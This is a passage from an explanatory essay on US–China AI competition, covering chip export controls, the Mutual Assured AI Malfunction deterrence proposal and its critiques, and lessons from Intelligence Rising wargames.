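Days before the summit, the United States and nine partners, not including China, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. A Chinese spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groups. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei likewise wants to coordinate with China while tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and taking measures against model theft. The controls give America a lead that lets it slow down without being overtaken, but they also give China a reason to see the slowdown as a way of keeping it behind.

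### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, proposed a way to restrain rivals without an agreement. They argue that a state has a strong reason to stop a rival from building a superintelligence, because the rival may dominate everyone if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if it loses control. A rival that knows this has a reason not to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation of the great powers.

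A state trying to stop a rival begins with spying, then moves to covert sabotage of training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort to physical strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. Satellites can spot a new data centre but not a better training method running on existing chips. A foreign government that counted only chips would have missed Anthropic's recent speed-up. Defenders of the strategy reply that states have spies, that large projects leak, and that deterrence can work without a precise limit. The AI Futures Project considers American companies' security poor, which supports the defenders for now. But the better a company protects its models from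 theft, the harder it is for a rival state to tell whether it should be alarmed.

An attack might also slow the leader too little. Developers spread their work over many sites and can copy a model's weights in hours. By the square-root rule, a leader that lost half its research compute would still work at 71% of its old pace, and one that lost nine tenths would work at 32%. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. One reply is that delay is often enough, particularly if the attacker is only a few months behind and can repeat the attack.

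The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure how the other would respond to a missile strike on a data centre, or to a cyberattack that also cut power to hospitals. Sabotage also works best early, when a threatening project is hardest to tell from an ordinary one. Defenders answer that the covert steps come first and that an unrestrained race could end in war too. The danger of a race is a fair point, but the threat still isn't safe, because a mistaken attack on a harmless project could start the conflict that the strategy is meant to prevent.

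Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project look more useful as support for an agreement to slow down than as a replacement for one. Inspections under the agreement would reduce the risk of attacking the wrong project, and the threat of sabotage would give states another reason not to cheat. Threats between states do nothing about competition between companies in the same country.

### Playing the race out

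Nobody has tested an agreement or a sabotage threat between states that both have advanced AI, but people have acted out the rivalry in games. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Each turn, they choose policies and technologies to develop, until the game reaches AI powerful enough to transform the world. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues published lessons from 43 of these games, drawing on the experience of the people who ran them over four years.

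Races between the teams tended to make the simulated world less stable, and governments struggled to align their interests with those of their companies. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who started with strong reasons to compete.

Lessons from facilitators' experience are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The facilitators also designed the rules and judged the results, so their expectations may have shaped the outcomes, and losing had no consequences for players outside the game. But the games included negotiation, which the mathematical models leave out. Players could propose an agreement from the first turn, but getting rivals to accept one before the race was nearly over was hard.
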